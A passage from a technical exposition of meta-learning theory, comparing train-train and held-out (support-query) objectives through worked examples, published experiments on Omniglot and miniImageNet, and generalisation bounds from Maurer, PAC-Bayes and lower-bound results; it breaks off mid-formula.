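Chen and colleagues call the leave-one-out error "almost" unbiased and the support-query error unbiased, but their comparison gives support-query training additional examples for the query set. If every task has $n$ examples, a single split can at best estimate the transfer risk at $n-1$, the same as leave-one-out. The idea also predates their paper, as a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) pointed out, since Maurer had given results for leave-one-out in 2005.

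One can also vary $r$. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) draws a random number of observations from a patient's record at each training step and trains a network to predict the record from them. This suits a network that will receive records of many lengths. The score covers the full record, including the observations the network received, so part of the score is training error.

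### Why the minimum is too optimistic

The proof of unbiasedness assumed that the algorithm was fixed before anyone looked at the data. But meta-learning chooses the meta-parameter for its low error on the held-out examples. Those examples are then no longer fresh for the chosen algorithm, so its held-out error underestimates its transfer risk on average.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the buses with $r=0$. The objective is then the average squared difference between $h$ and the recorded delays, so it is lowest when $h$ is the average delay. At $h=5$ the objective's expected value is 5, which is also the lowest transfer risk available without training data. With ten routes and four journeys on each, the average of the forty delays fits those delays better than 5 does, so the minimum of the objective is 4.8 on average. The chosen $h$ has an expected transfer risk of 5.2 on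 new routes. With a thousand routes, the minimum is 4.998 on average and the expected transfer risk is 5.002.

This holds in general. On any meta-sample, the minimum of the objective is no higher than its value at the meta-parameter with the lowest transfer risk at $r$. On average, that value equals the lowest achievable risk. So the expected minimum is at or below the lowest achievable risk, while the chosen meta-parameter's actual risk is at or above it.

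A flexible meta-parameter can make the gap very large. For example, the representation with one detector for each Omniglot training character has almost no held-out error on the training tasks. Exposing the problem therefore requires holding out whole characters rather than just drawings. *RepICL* (2026) trains one network to classify from examples across several datasets and types of image features, and keeps the version that is most accurate on separate validation tasks. Measuring the final result then requires a third set of tasks.

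More tasks reduce the gap between the minimised support-query error and the transfer risk at the same support size, but more examples per task may not. Chen and colleagues bound this gap, assuming that the $T$ tasks are independent draws from the environment. Under smoothness conditions, their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and doesn't depend on the number of examples per task.

### Episodes from a fixed pool of classes

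In image classification, the training tasks are rarely independent, because training episodes share classes just as test episodes do. The usual version of miniImageNet has 64 training classes, and the network can learn their peculiarities even if no two episodes use the same five classes. Counting each episode as a new task would make the bound's $T$ far too large.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning* (2020) varied the size of the pool and found that prototypical networks overfitted when there were few training classes or few images per class. In another experiment, one-shot accuracy rose with the number of classes and levelled off above 48. Adding episodes without adding classes improves accuracy much less. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* trained MAML and prototypical networks on 500,000 episodes instead of 100,000, and accuracy barely improved.

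Setlur and colleagues also tested trained learners on task distributions ranging from episodes of training classes to episodes of new classes. As the share of new classes increased, accuracy never rose and the ranking of the methods changed. The method with the lowest held-out error on the training classes therefore may not be the best one on new classes.

Setlur, Li and Smith (2020), in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*, found evidence against the common belief that more diverse training tasks improve the result.

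Recent methods build and choose episodes more carefully. *RepICL* shuffles the class labels in every episode. If dogs were always class 3, the network could learn to recognise dogs and ignore the support set, which would work on the training classes and fail on new ones. *RepICL* also samples tasks so that very large datasets don't dominate training.

*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares uniform sampling with a scheme that favours unusual tasks. The scheme arranges the training tasks in a tree by similarity and gives each a weight of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of branchings between the root and the task. If one of four tasks splits off at the first branching, another at the second and the last two at the third, their weights are $\frac12$, $\frac14$, $\frac18$ and $\frac18$, whereas uniform sampling would give each $\frac14$.

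With such weights, the objective is unbiased for a different environment. If favouring unusual bus routes raised the variance of the route averages from 1 to 4, the best $w$ for four journeys would become 0.8. On routes from the original environment, this $w$ has a transfer risk of 4.68 instead of 4.50. Dividing each episode's loss by its relative sampling weight would restore the original average but also undo the emphasis on unusual tasks. Reweighting makes sense if one expects unusual tasks to be more common later, or cares more about them.

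No sampling scheme can make up for a pool with very few tasks. *ProMeta* (2026) predicts whether a drug molecule will make a cell destroy a particular protein, which depends on an enzyme called an E3 ligase. Each training episode uses a sample of active and inactive molecules for the ligases in the training pool, and the test episodes use other ligases, with as few as two support molecules per class. Sampling new molecules produces more episodes but no new ligases. The test on rare ligases has the same limit, because its 15 episodes come from five ligases with three random seeds each.

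## When holding data out helps and when it hurts

Holding examples out gives an unbiased score, but an example that tests the predictor can't also train it. If each task has 30 images, an even split leaves 15 for training and 15 for testing, while the train-train objective uses all 30 for both. Two papers compared these objectives at about the same time and came to opposite conclusions. Bai and colleagues found that reusing the examples can give a better result, both in theory and on image benchmarks. Saunshi and colleagues found that reusing them can produce a nearly useless representation. In one of their experiments, accuracy was 97.90% with held-out examples and 49.20% without.

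The theorems are compatible, because they concern different meta-parameters. The experiments are harder to reconcile.

### Learning a centre

Bai and colleagues study linear regression with biased regularisation, where meta-learning chooses the centre $h$ towards which the inner algorithm pulls a task's weights.

Their first theorem, which favours splitting, relies on the environment mentioned earlier in which the train-train objective is minimized at the wrong $h$. One can check this counterexample by hand. Every task is the same, and each example is equally likely to be $x=1,y=3$ or $x=3,y=-1$. The predictor is $wx$. No $w$ fits both points, and the best is $w=0$, with a risk of 5.

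Suppose the inner algorithm sees one example and minimises $(y-wx)^2+(w-h)^2$. It returns $(h+3)/2$ after the first kind of example and $(h-3)/10$ after the second. The first kind pulls $w$ much too far towards 3 unless $h$ counteracts it, so the transfer risk is lowest at $h\approx-2.8$, where it is 5.9. But the train-train objective measures error on the example the algorithm has just seen, so it is lowest at $h\approx2.1$, where the transfer risk is 21.4.

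The linear model is wrong for these tasks, but Bai and colleagues then consider a case where it is exactly right. Each task has its own weight vector, the labels contain no noise, and the inputs have the same distribution in every task and are independent of the weights. In expectation, both objectives are then minimized at the mean of the tasks' weight vectors, which is also the best centre. They differ only in how precisely they estimate that mean from $T$ tasks.

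For Gaussian inputs and many tasks, the squared distance between the estimated and true centres is about $CR^2/T$. Here $R^2$ is the average squared distance of a task's weights from their mean, and $C$ depends on the method. Averaging the true weight vectors of the $T$ tasks would give $C=1$. Let $g=d/n$ be the ratio of dimensions to examples per task. When $d$ and $n$ are large and each method has its best settings,

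$$C_{\text{train-train}}\le\max\left(1+\frac{5g}{27},\;\frac{5}{27}+g\right),\qquad C_{\text{train-validation}}=1+g.$$

The first constant is smaller for every $g$. Since the error is proportional to $1/T$, the ratio of the constants shows how many times as many tasks the train-validation method needs for the same precision:

| $g$ | Train-train, at most | Train-validation | Ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
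| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 3 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4 | 1.26 |

Simulations with 60 dimensions and 20 examples per task closely matched the theory.

The best train-validation setting holds out every example ($r=0$) and does no adaptation until a new task arrives. This makes its objective ordinary least-squares regression on the pooled examples of all the tasks, so the theorem compares the train-train objective with joint training. The result is less surprising than it looks, because when the penalty $\lambda$ is very large, the inner algorithm barely moves from $h$ and the train-train objective becomes the same pooled regression. With the best $\lambda$, the train-train objective therefore can't do worse than joint training.

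A version of the roadworks example shows where the improvement comes from. Each bus route has one recorded day, on which the bus is equally likely to pass one set of roadworks or three. The delay per set varies between routes but is constant on each route, so a single day reveals it exactly, and the best estimate of the mean is a plain average over routes. Pooled regression weights each route by the square of its number of sets. A route with three sets counts nine times as much as a route with one, which makes the variance of the estimate 1.64 times that of the plain average. In the train-train objective, a route with $x$ sets has a weight proportional to

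$$\frac{x^2}{(x^2+\lambda)^2}.$$

With $\lambda=3$ the two weights are equal, and the estimate is the plain average.

The theorem is most relevant for $g>1$. If $n\ge d$ and there is no noise, each dataset determines its task's weights exactly, so solving every task separately and averaging the answers gives $C=1$, which is better than either objective. A new task with that many examples needs no centre. The theorem also assumes the best $\lambda$, which can't be found by minimizing the train-train error, because that error is lowest with no penalty.

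Noise also changes the comparison. Suppose each day's delay contains noise whose variance is four times the between-route variance of the delay per set. In units of that between-route variance divided by $T$, the error of the estimated mean is then 3.2 for $\lambda=3$ and 2.4 for pooled regression, so the setting that was ideal without noise is now a poor choice. A larger $\lambda$ would make the train-train estimate as accurate as the pooled one or slightly more accurate.

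Even without noise, the train-train objective doesn't outperform every way of holding data out. The theorem covers only a single split per task. In simulations with 200 examples per task, Bai and colleagues averaged the validation error over all the splits that train on one example and test on the other 199. This average did slightly better than the train-train objective for some numbers of dimensions. With 40 examples per task, the train-train objective still did better than leave-one-out.

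Bai and colleagues also compared the objectives on images, using a network with four convolutional layers. With an even split for the train-validation method, these were the accuracies on miniImageNet:

| Test tasks | Train-validation | Train-train |
|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 48.76% | 50.77% |
| 5-way 5-shot | 63.56% | 67.43% |
| 20-way 1-shot | 17.52% | 21.17% |
| 20-way 5-shot | 21.32% | 34.30% |

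On tieredImageNet, the train-train method outperformed the train-validation method by an average of 6.4 percentage points across four kinds of task. The train-validation method did worse even with the best of the three splits described earlier.

Their suggested explanation is that these image tasks resemble the noiseless model, because some network can label almost every image correctly. That is plausible for photographs with reliable labels, but the results of Saunshi and colleagues suggest it can't be the whole explanation.

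### Learning a representation

Saunshi and colleagues study meta-learning that chooses a representation. Their tasks are linear regressions in $d$ dimensions with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Every task's weight vector lies in the same unknown $k$-dimensional subspace, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The representation is a $d\times d$ matrix that transforms the input, and the inner algorithm fits a linear predictor to the transformed input. The ideal matrix keeps the $k$ useful directions and discards the rest, so the number of examples a new task needs for a given excess error is proportional to $k$. Without a useful representation, that number is proportional to $d$.

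They prove that the train-train objective can't guarantee this saving, even with unlimited training tasks. For any dataset size and any penalty on the predictor's weights, some matrices bring the objective arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value but still leave a new task needing on the order of $d$ examples. One of them is the identity matrix multiplied by a large number. It keeps every direction, so it contains no information about the subspace. The multiplication makes the penalty negligible, because features ten times larger need weights ten times smaller, which reduces the squared penalty by a factor of 100.

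Label noise makes the problem worse. In the simulation, $d=50$, $k=5$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and each task has 16 examples. With the ideal representation, the inner algorithm adjusts only five weights. These can fit the signal and, by chance, about five-sixteenths of the noise, so the average training error can't go below $0.25\times11/16\approx0.17$.

With 16 directions, the inner algorithm has as many weights as examples, so it can fit every label exactly, including the noise, and the training error falls to zero. Only five directions carry any signal, but each extra one up to the sixteenth makes a lower training error possible. Minimising the objective closely enough therefore requires a representation with too many directions, and on a new task the inner algorithm uses the spare ones to fit noise again. If the labels had no noise, five directions would be enough for zero training error, so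 minimising the objective would neither favour extra directions nor rule them out.

Held-out examples reverse the incentive, since the noise in the training labels doesn't recur in the test labels. If the representation keeps $q$ directions and the inner algorithm trains on $r>q+1$ examples without a penalty, fitting noise adds

$$\sigma^2\frac{q}{r-q-1}$$

to the held-out error. With $r=20$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, this is 0.09 for five directions and 0.28 for ten. Discarding a direction that carries signal also raises the error. For small but nonzero noise and an $r$ of at least a constant multiple of $k$, Saunshi and colleagues prove that every representation close enough to the minimum keeps exactly $k$ directions, and that these nearly coincide with the right ones. The number of examples a new task needs is then on the order of $k$, even if it differs from the number used in training.

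The theorem about the train-train objective says only that bad near-minimisers exist, and an optimiser might avoid them. An earlier proof, which Saunshi and colleagues mention, shows that gradient descent on this objective does find the right direction when $k=1$ and each task has unlimited data. In the simulation, training avoided the worst outcome but still did badly. These are the errors on new tasks with 15 examples each, including the unavoidable 0.25 from noise:

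| Representation | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 0.99 |
| Train-train, no penalty | 0.85 |
| Train-train, best of the penalties tried | 0.69 |
| Train-validation, no penalty | 0.40 |
| True subspace | 0.38 |

The five strongest directions of the best train-train matrix were within about 5 degrees of the true subspace, so training without a split had found the signal. But it had mostly failed to discard the other 45 directions. The top five made up only 24% of the matrix's total size, compared with 95% for the train-validation matrix.

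### Omniglot with and without a split

Saunshi and colleagues then tested both objectives on Omniglot. Each training task had twice as many images as a test task provides for learning, and the train-validation method used half of them for training and half for testing. In one set of experiments, they learned a representation and adapted only the final linear classifier to each task. In the other, they used implicit MAML, from *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019), which adapts all of a network's weights and penalises their distance from the shared starting point.

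| One-shot tasks | Train-validation | Train-train |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, 5-way | 97.30% | 89.00% |
| Representation, 20-way | 92.30% | 88.20% |
| Implicit MAML, 5-way | 97.90% | 49.20% |
| Implicit MAML, 20-way | 91.00% | 18.30% |

The train-train figures reflect tuning. For the 5-way representation, train-train accuracy was 67.8% with no penalty on the classifier's weights and 89.0% with the best of six settings, while train-validation accuracy stayed between 96.5% and 97.7% throughout. For implicit MAML, train-train accuracy never exceeded 49.2% with penalties from 0 to 10.

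Wider networks increased the gap, as expected if the problem is too much capacity to fit. Widening each layer of a fully connected network from 64 to 2,048 units raised train-validation accuracy from 87.8% to 91.6% and lowered train-train accuracy from 80.6% to 67.8%. The wide train-train network had kept the information needed to recognise characters, since a linear classifier on its features could separate all 413 characters in a test when given plenty of labelled drawings. But when the classifier had only one drawing per character, there were too many other features it could use instead.

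With no penalty on the classifier, adding a penalty on the size of the features improved train-train accuracy from 67.8% to 94.7%. The best combination of the two penalties reached 95.1%. Explicit regularisation therefore gave most of the benefit of splitting the data, but accuracy was still about two points lower than with the split, and there was one more setting to tune.

### Which meta-parameters are safe to learn from training error

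In the original bus example, the train-train objective gave a good $h$ but a bad $w$, because only $w$ affects how closely the inner algorithm fits the noise in its own data. The same distinction explains most of the disagreement between the theorems. Adding directions to a representation changes how much noise the inner algorithm can fit, whereas moving the centre in linear regression with a fixed penalty does not.

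If the linear model is right and the tasks' weights are unrelated to their inputs, label noise makes the estimated centre less precise but doesn't shift the minimum of the train-train objective. The constants that Bai and colleagues derive depend on the labels being noiseless, but the estimated centre would be unbiased even with noise. A wrong model can bias the choice of centre, as the example with two points shows. When a representation is learned instead of a centre, noise is the reason the objective favours superfluous directions.

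The step size of gradient descent is a third kind of meta-parameter, and it behaves as this account predicts. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) analyses noisy linear regression in which gradient descent takes a fixed number of steps from zero, so the step size affects how closely it fits the training data. When there are half as many examples as dimensions and the noise is large, tuning the step size on training error does much worse than tuning it on held-out error. In this setting a predictor can fit every noisy label exactly, and a good algorithm has to stop before it does.

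Wang and colleagues show that when there are many more examples than dimensions, tuning on training error gives an error close to the optimal $d\sigma^2/n$. Ordinary least squares achieves that error by fitting the data as closely as it can, so encouraging a close fit does little harm. They found a similar pattern in experiments with a neural network as the optimiser.

A neural network's starting point is harder to classify. It has the form of a centre, since the inner algorithm either starts there or is penalised for moving away. But it also determines the network's features, which affect how easily a small change in the weights can fit arbitrary labels. This probably explains why implicit MAML failed so badly without a split, even though it learns a starting point and penalises distance from it. The theorem on linear centres doesn't contradict this result, because it assumes fixed features.

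### What the image experiments compared

Saunshi and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflicting image results. They write that the findings don't contradict each other because Bai and colleagues tested Meta-MinibatchProx, which adds a regularisation term to the train-train objective. This description of Meta-MinibatchProx is right, since Zhou and colleagues include the regularisation term in each task's score.

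But Bai and colleagues describe a different objective, in which the penalty affects only the inner algorithm and the score is the plain loss on the same examples. They attribute this objective to Meta-MinibatchProx, which may be the source of the confusion, but they also write that they changed some details of the earlier methods so that their two versions would differ only in the split. Their appendix describes computing gradients through the inner algorithm's solution, which the objective of Meta-MinibatchProx doesn't require. So by their account, they tested the plain train-train objective with a regularised inner algorithm, though only the code could show whether the experiments matched this description.

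If they did, regularisation of the score can't explain the difference, because Saunshi and colleagues also used a penalty inside the inner algorithm in their implicit MAML experiments. They say their poor result was on "the same dataset", but their implicit MAML results are for Omniglot, while Bai and colleagues report results for miniImageNet and tieredImageNet.

The closest comparison is on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, where Saunshi and colleagues tested only the version that learns a representation. Their train-validation accuracy was 65.4%, close to the 63.6% that Bai and colleagues obtained. Their train-train accuracy was between 33.5% and 40.2%, compared with 67.4% for Bai and colleagues. Optimisation had worked in Saunshi and colleagues' train-train runs, where the loss was below 0.0001, but the networks had learned little that transferred.

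Several differences could account for a gap of 27 points. Bai and colleagues adapted the whole network and took only a few gradient steps in the inner algorithm, and taking so few steps limits how closely the network can fit. For the representation, Saunshi and colleagues took 100 steps and adapted only the last layer. Bai and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, the penalty and a limit on the size of gradients for both methods. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made reuse work in one case and fail in the other.

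All these scores date from 2020 and 2021 and come from small networks, so they are useful for comparing objectives but not for judging current few-shot accuracy. The reported margins of error, about one point, don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test classes. That uncertainty matters for the two-point difference on 5-way one-shot tasks, but it could hardly explain the gap between 40% and 67%.

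### After the dispute

Some later papers drew a general rule from one side's results. *TaskMix* (2022), which trains MAML to recognise what a speaker wants, cites Bai and colleagues as showing that splitting is inferior, so it samples the inner and outer data from the same set. That goes well beyond their theorem, which concerns the centre of noiseless linear tasks. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022), on meta-learning for communication systems, instead recommends splitting each task's data into training and validation parts, because reusing the data may cause overfitting to the training tasks. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) treats the two results as compatible, with one applying to transferring parameters and the other to transferring representations.

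Later theory strengthens the case for splitting when the meta-parameter is a representation. Saunshi and colleagues analysed representations near the minimum without showing that training reaches them. Yüksel, Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *First-order ANIL provably learns representations despite overparametrization*, analyse the training itself for a two-layer linear network with unlimited tasks. The inner algorithm takes one gradient step on the last layer, and the outer update uses the gradient of the error on separate examples, omitting second derivatives. They prove that the network converges to the right $k$-dimensional subspace and discards all other directions, even if its width exceeds $k$.

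The network discards superfluous directions because the training part is small. An inner step based on a few examples has random error in every direction the network keeps, and this error worsens performance on the held-out examples. The error is present even if the labels are noiseless, because a few random inputs give only a rough estimate of the task. As the training part grows, the error shrinks and the network discards these directions more slowly, and with unlimited examples per task it never discards them. This agrees with the image experiments of Bai and colleagues, in which the smallest training part did at least as well as the larger ones. Yüksel and colleagues assume a split from the start, citing Saunshi and colleagues, so their theorem doesn't compare the two objectives.

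The same labelled examples can serve for both testing and adaptation if the model is tested on them first. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) presents a task's examples as a sequence of small batches instead of splitting them into support and query sets. The model predicts the labels of each batch using its current memory, then updates the memory with that batch. If the examples are independent draws from the task, the loss on each batch is an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk for the number of examples already in memory. The objective averages over several dataset sizes, which suits a system that must make predictions while its data are still arriving. For a system that will always receive exactly $n$ examples, the losses on early batches measure performance at the wrong dataset size.

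## Bounds on the transfer risk and their use as objectives

A low value of either surrogate does not guarantee a low transfer risk. Train-train error can be zero for a useless algorithm, and held-out error is too optimistic once a meta-learner has minimised it. A bound corrects for this by adding a penalty. It is a formula $B$ that one can calculate from the meta-sample, and for every environment it satisfies

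$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{E}_n(\hat A)\le B\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\hat A$ is the algorithm that meta-learning chose. The probability is over the meta-samples that the environment might produce, so with $\delta=0.05$ at least 95% of them give a true bound. Nobody needs to know the environment, as long as the observed tasks and the new one are independent draws from it.

A bound that holds for every environment can be loose. Flipping each of a million coins once doesn't reveal whether the coins are fair or each is fixed to land on one side. An algorithm that predicts a repeat of the flip it saw has a transfer risk of 0.5 on fair coins, so a valid bound must be at least 0.5 for nearly all such meta-samples, even when the coins are fixed and the algorithm's risk is 0.

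### Splitting the transfer risk

Maurer derives bounds by adding and subtracting the future empirical risk, which is the average training error on datasets from new tasks:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(A)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\hat R_Z(A(Z))}_{\text{future empirical risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[R_\mu(A(Z))-\hat R_Z(A(Z))\big]}_{\text{within-task gap}}.$$

The future empirical risk is the expected training error on a new dataset, and we can measure this error on each observed dataset. Ordinary learning theory therefore applies directly if we treat each dataset as an example and the algorithm as a predictor. The error in estimating this risk from the $T$ observed datasets shrinks as $T$ grows.

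The within-task gap is harder to bound, because training errors contain no information about it. Maurer replaces it with the largest value it could take for any task and any algorithm the meta-learner might return. That value usually falls as $n$ grows and doesn't depend on $T$.

A bound on the transfer risk must limit both parts. In the bus example with $w=1$ and four journeys per route, a company with a million routes could estimate the future empirical risk of 3 almost exactly, but the transfer risk would still be 5. Maurer makes the same point about a nearest-neighbour rule. Its future training errors are almost always zero, so one can predict them perfectly and still have no guarantee about the rule's predictions.

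The expected value of the leave-one-out error is the transfer risk for $n-1$ examples, so a bound that uses it in place of the training error only has to account for the error from sampling tasks.

### A choice among K algorithms

Suppose the meta-learner picks whichever of $K$ algorithms has the lowest leave-one-out error on average over the observed tasks. For one algorithm fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average falls more than $\epsilon$ below its expected value to $e^{-2T\epsilon^2}$. The chance that it happens to any of the $K$ is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $Ke^{-2T\epsilon^2}=\delta$ gives Maurer's bound for the chosen algorithm:

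$$\mathcal{E}_{n-1}(\hat A)\le\text{its average leave-one-out error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

The penalty depends on $K$ only through its logarithm. With 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, it is 0.039 for a single algorithm, 0.062 for a hundred and 0.092 for a million. Trying a few hundred settings of a step size or a regularisation strength therefore adds little to the penalty.

Maurer also notes that meta-learning is pointless if all the algorithms have the same average error on the meta-sample. With 1,000 tasks and a hundred algorithms, his argument guarantees an improvement over picking an algorithm at random if the lowest average error is more than about 0.10 below the mean for all hundred.

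Counting algorithms gives a useless bound when the meta-learner chooses the starting point of a neural network. A million parameters stored in 32 bits each allow $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the penalty with 1,000 tasks is about 105. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.1 billion tasks. Many of those settings give almost the same algorithm, so finer bounds count only the algorithms needed to approximate all the others. This number can still be enormous for a flexible network.

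### Stability

A bound can also be based on how strongly the result depends on any one piece of data, rather than on the number of algorithms. An inner algorithm is uniformly $\beta$-stable if removing one example from its dataset never changes its predictor's loss on any data point by more than $\beta$. A nearest-neighbour rule is unstable in this sense, because removing an example can turn a correct answer at that point into a wrong one. Regularised least squares is stable, and Maurer quotes $\beta=2/(\lambda n)$ for inputs of length at most 1 and outputs between 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength.

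Stability limits the within-task gap to $2\beta$. Removing an example from the training set changes the loss on that example by at most $\beta$, so the average training error is at most $\beta$ below the average leave-one-out error. In expectation, the leave-one-out error equals the transfer risk for $n-1$ examples, and adding one more example raises that risk by at most another $\beta$.

Maurer applies the same idea to tasks. Suppose that removing one task's dataset from the meta-sample never changes the learned algorithm's training error, on any dataset, by more than $\beta'$. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then for every environment, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

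$$\mathcal{E}_n(\hat A)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat R_{Z_t}\big(\hat A(Z_t)\big)+2\beta'+(4T\beta'+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}+2\beta.$$

This is Theorem 1 of the 2005 paper. The penalty for $M=1$, $n=20$, $\beta'=1/T$, $\beta=1/n$ and 95% confidence is:

| Term | 1,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2\beta'$ | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Term with the square root | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| $2\beta$ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
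| Total | 0.296 | 0.119 |

An algorithm with a training error of 0.10 on a thousand tasks would therefore have a transfer risk guaranteed to be at most about 0.40. More tasks can lower this bound to 0.20 but no further, because the remaining 0.10 above the training error depends only on the number of examples per task.

The standard stability bound for a single dataset of 20 examples is far worse. With the same $\beta$, its penalty is 1.47, which makes the bound useless when no loss exceeds 1. Maurer explains that this bound has to hold for almost every individual dataset, whereas the transfer risk is an average over datasets. Meta-learning bounds can therefore be informative even when each dataset is too small for any ordinary guarantee.

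Maurer tests the theorem on a method that trains a regression function on each observed task and uses their outputs as additional features for new tasks. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much these features count. With 1,000 tasks, 20 examples each and $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0.24 at weight 0 and 0.55 at weight $\frac12$. At weight $\frac12$, meta-learning therefore improves the guarantee only if it reduces the training error by more than 0.31. Both guarantees are weak, since always predicting $\frac12$ has a squared error of at most 0.25 when the outputs lie between 0 and 1.

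The theorem holds only for settings fixed in advance, so it doesn't allow choosing the weight that gives the lowest bound. Maurer calls this a major weakness of the method. With $K$ candidate weights, one could apply the theorem to each with $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$, but the bound would then depend on $\ln K$ again. Maurer suggests that a more principled method would minimise the average training error plus a penalty on the algorithm itself.

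### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised predictors. Before seeing a task's data, the learner fixes a probability distribution $P$ over predictors, called the prior. After seeing the data, it chooses another distribution $Q$, called the posterior, and draws its predictor from $Q$. The bound holds for every choice of $Q$ at once, so the learner can choose $Q$ to minimise it. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $Q$ to $P$, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The divergence is small if the prior already favoured good predictors.

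In meta-learning, the prior is the meta-parameter. Because it is learned from the observed tasks, it is no longer fixed before the data are seen, so the theory adds another level. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, and Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, start with a fixed distribution over priors, the hyper-prior, and learn a second one, the hyper-posterior, from the meta-sample. For a new task, the learner draws a prior from the hyper-posterior and then forms a posterior using the task's data.

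The penalty therefore contains two kinds of divergence. Let $D_0$ be the divergence from the hyper-posterior to the hyper-prior, and $D_t$ the average divergence from the posterior of task $t$ to a prior drawn from the hyper-posterior. Let $\hat R_t$ be the average training error of the randomised predictor on task $t$. For losses between 0 and 1 and any positive constants $a$ and $c$ fixed in advance, a simple version of the bound is

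$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat R_t+\frac1a\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T D_t+\frac{D_0+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}\right)+\frac{a}{8n}+\frac{D_0+\ln(2/\delta)}{c}+\frac{c}{8T}.$$

The terms with $a$ bound the gap between training error and risk on the observed tasks, and the terms with $c$ bound the error from having seen only $T$ tasks. The exact form differs between papers, and some have square roots where this version has constants to choose.

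The couriers from the first section, whose averages scatter around 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, illustrate how much a learned prior can lower the within-task penalty. Let the loss be 1 if a prediction is more than five minutes wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that priors and posteriors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and that each posterior is centred on the courier's true average. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 8. It averages 50.5 for a prior centred on 0 and 0.5 for a prior centred on 20. With 20 deliveries per courier, a thousand couriers, a suitable $a$ and $D_0$ around 10, the within-task penalty is about 1.12 for the first prior and about 0.11 for the second. The terms with $c$ add about 0.08 to the bound for the learned prior.

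Every quantity in the formula can be calculated from the meta-sample, so the bound can serve as the training objective. Minimising it balances fitting the posteriors to their tasks against keeping them close to a shared prior and keeping the distribution over priors close to the hyper-prior. For neural networks, Amit and Meir give each weight a normal distribution and adjust the means and variances by gradient descent.

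Part of the minimisation has an exact solution. For a given prior, the best posterior multiplies each predictor's prior probability by $e^{-a\hat R_{Z_t}(f)}$ and rescales the result to add up to one. The task's contribution to the objective is then

$$-\frac1a\ln\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,e^{-a\hat R_{Z_t}(f)}.$$

This quantity is low if predictors with a small training error are common under the prior. When the loss is a negative log-probability and $a=n$, it equals the negative logarithm of the data's marginal likelihood divided by $n$. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Statisticians have long fitted priors by maximising it, a practice called empirical Bayes. PACOH (Rothfuss et al., 2021) uses this solution to avoid optimising a separate posterior for every task. The best hyper-posterior then has a similar formula, which PACOH approximates for neural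 networks.

A related family of bounds uses mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the meta-sample and the meta-parameter learned from it. If training errors lie between 0 and 1, the average training error on the observed tasks differs from the future empirical risk by at most $\sqrt{I/(2T)}$ in expectation. When the meta-learner chooses among $K$ algorithms, $I$ is at most $\ln K$, so the penalty is nearly the same as before, but it is smaller if the choice depends only weakly on the data. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* takes this approach. The drawback for training is that $I$ depends on the unknown environment and can't be calculated from a single meta-sample, so each method needs its own upper bound on $I$.

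### Limits from below

The bounds so far are upper bounds, and one may be large only because its proof is crude. Lower bounds show how much of the error is unavoidable.

For linear regression with normal distributions, Konobeev and colleagues calculate how far past tasks can help. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, $\tau^2$ the variance of the tasks' weights in each of $d$ directions, and suppose the inputs are spread evenly over those directions. Even with infinitely many observed tasks, every method satisfies

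$$\frac{\mathcal{E}_n-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}\ge\left(\frac nd+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the buses, $\sigma^2=4$, $\tau^2=1$ and $d=1$. With four journeys the right-hand side is $\frac18$, which gives the familiar minimum of 4.5. The ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2=4$ has the same effect as four extra journeys, so knowledge of other routes can help no more than four extra journeys on the new one would. It would help more if the routes were more alike.

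With a finite number of tasks, the error in estimating the environment's mean adds to this minimum. For $T$ routes, counting the new one, any method that estimates the mean without bias has a transfer risk of at least $4.5+0.5/T$, and a suitably weighted form of biased regularisation attains this bound. For all methods, Konobeev and colleagues prove a lower bound in which the $0.5/T$ term is divided by about 26. This general bound has to be for the least favourable mean, because an algorithm with $h=5$ built in would reach 4.5 without observing any other routes.

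Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, obtain much more pessimistic limits because they consider the worst case. In their setting an adversary picks all the tasks, including the new one, and the learner must estimate the new task's parameters. For linear regression in $d$ dimensions with weight vectors of length at most 1, their lower bound is of order

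$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{2^{-d}\,nT+k},$$

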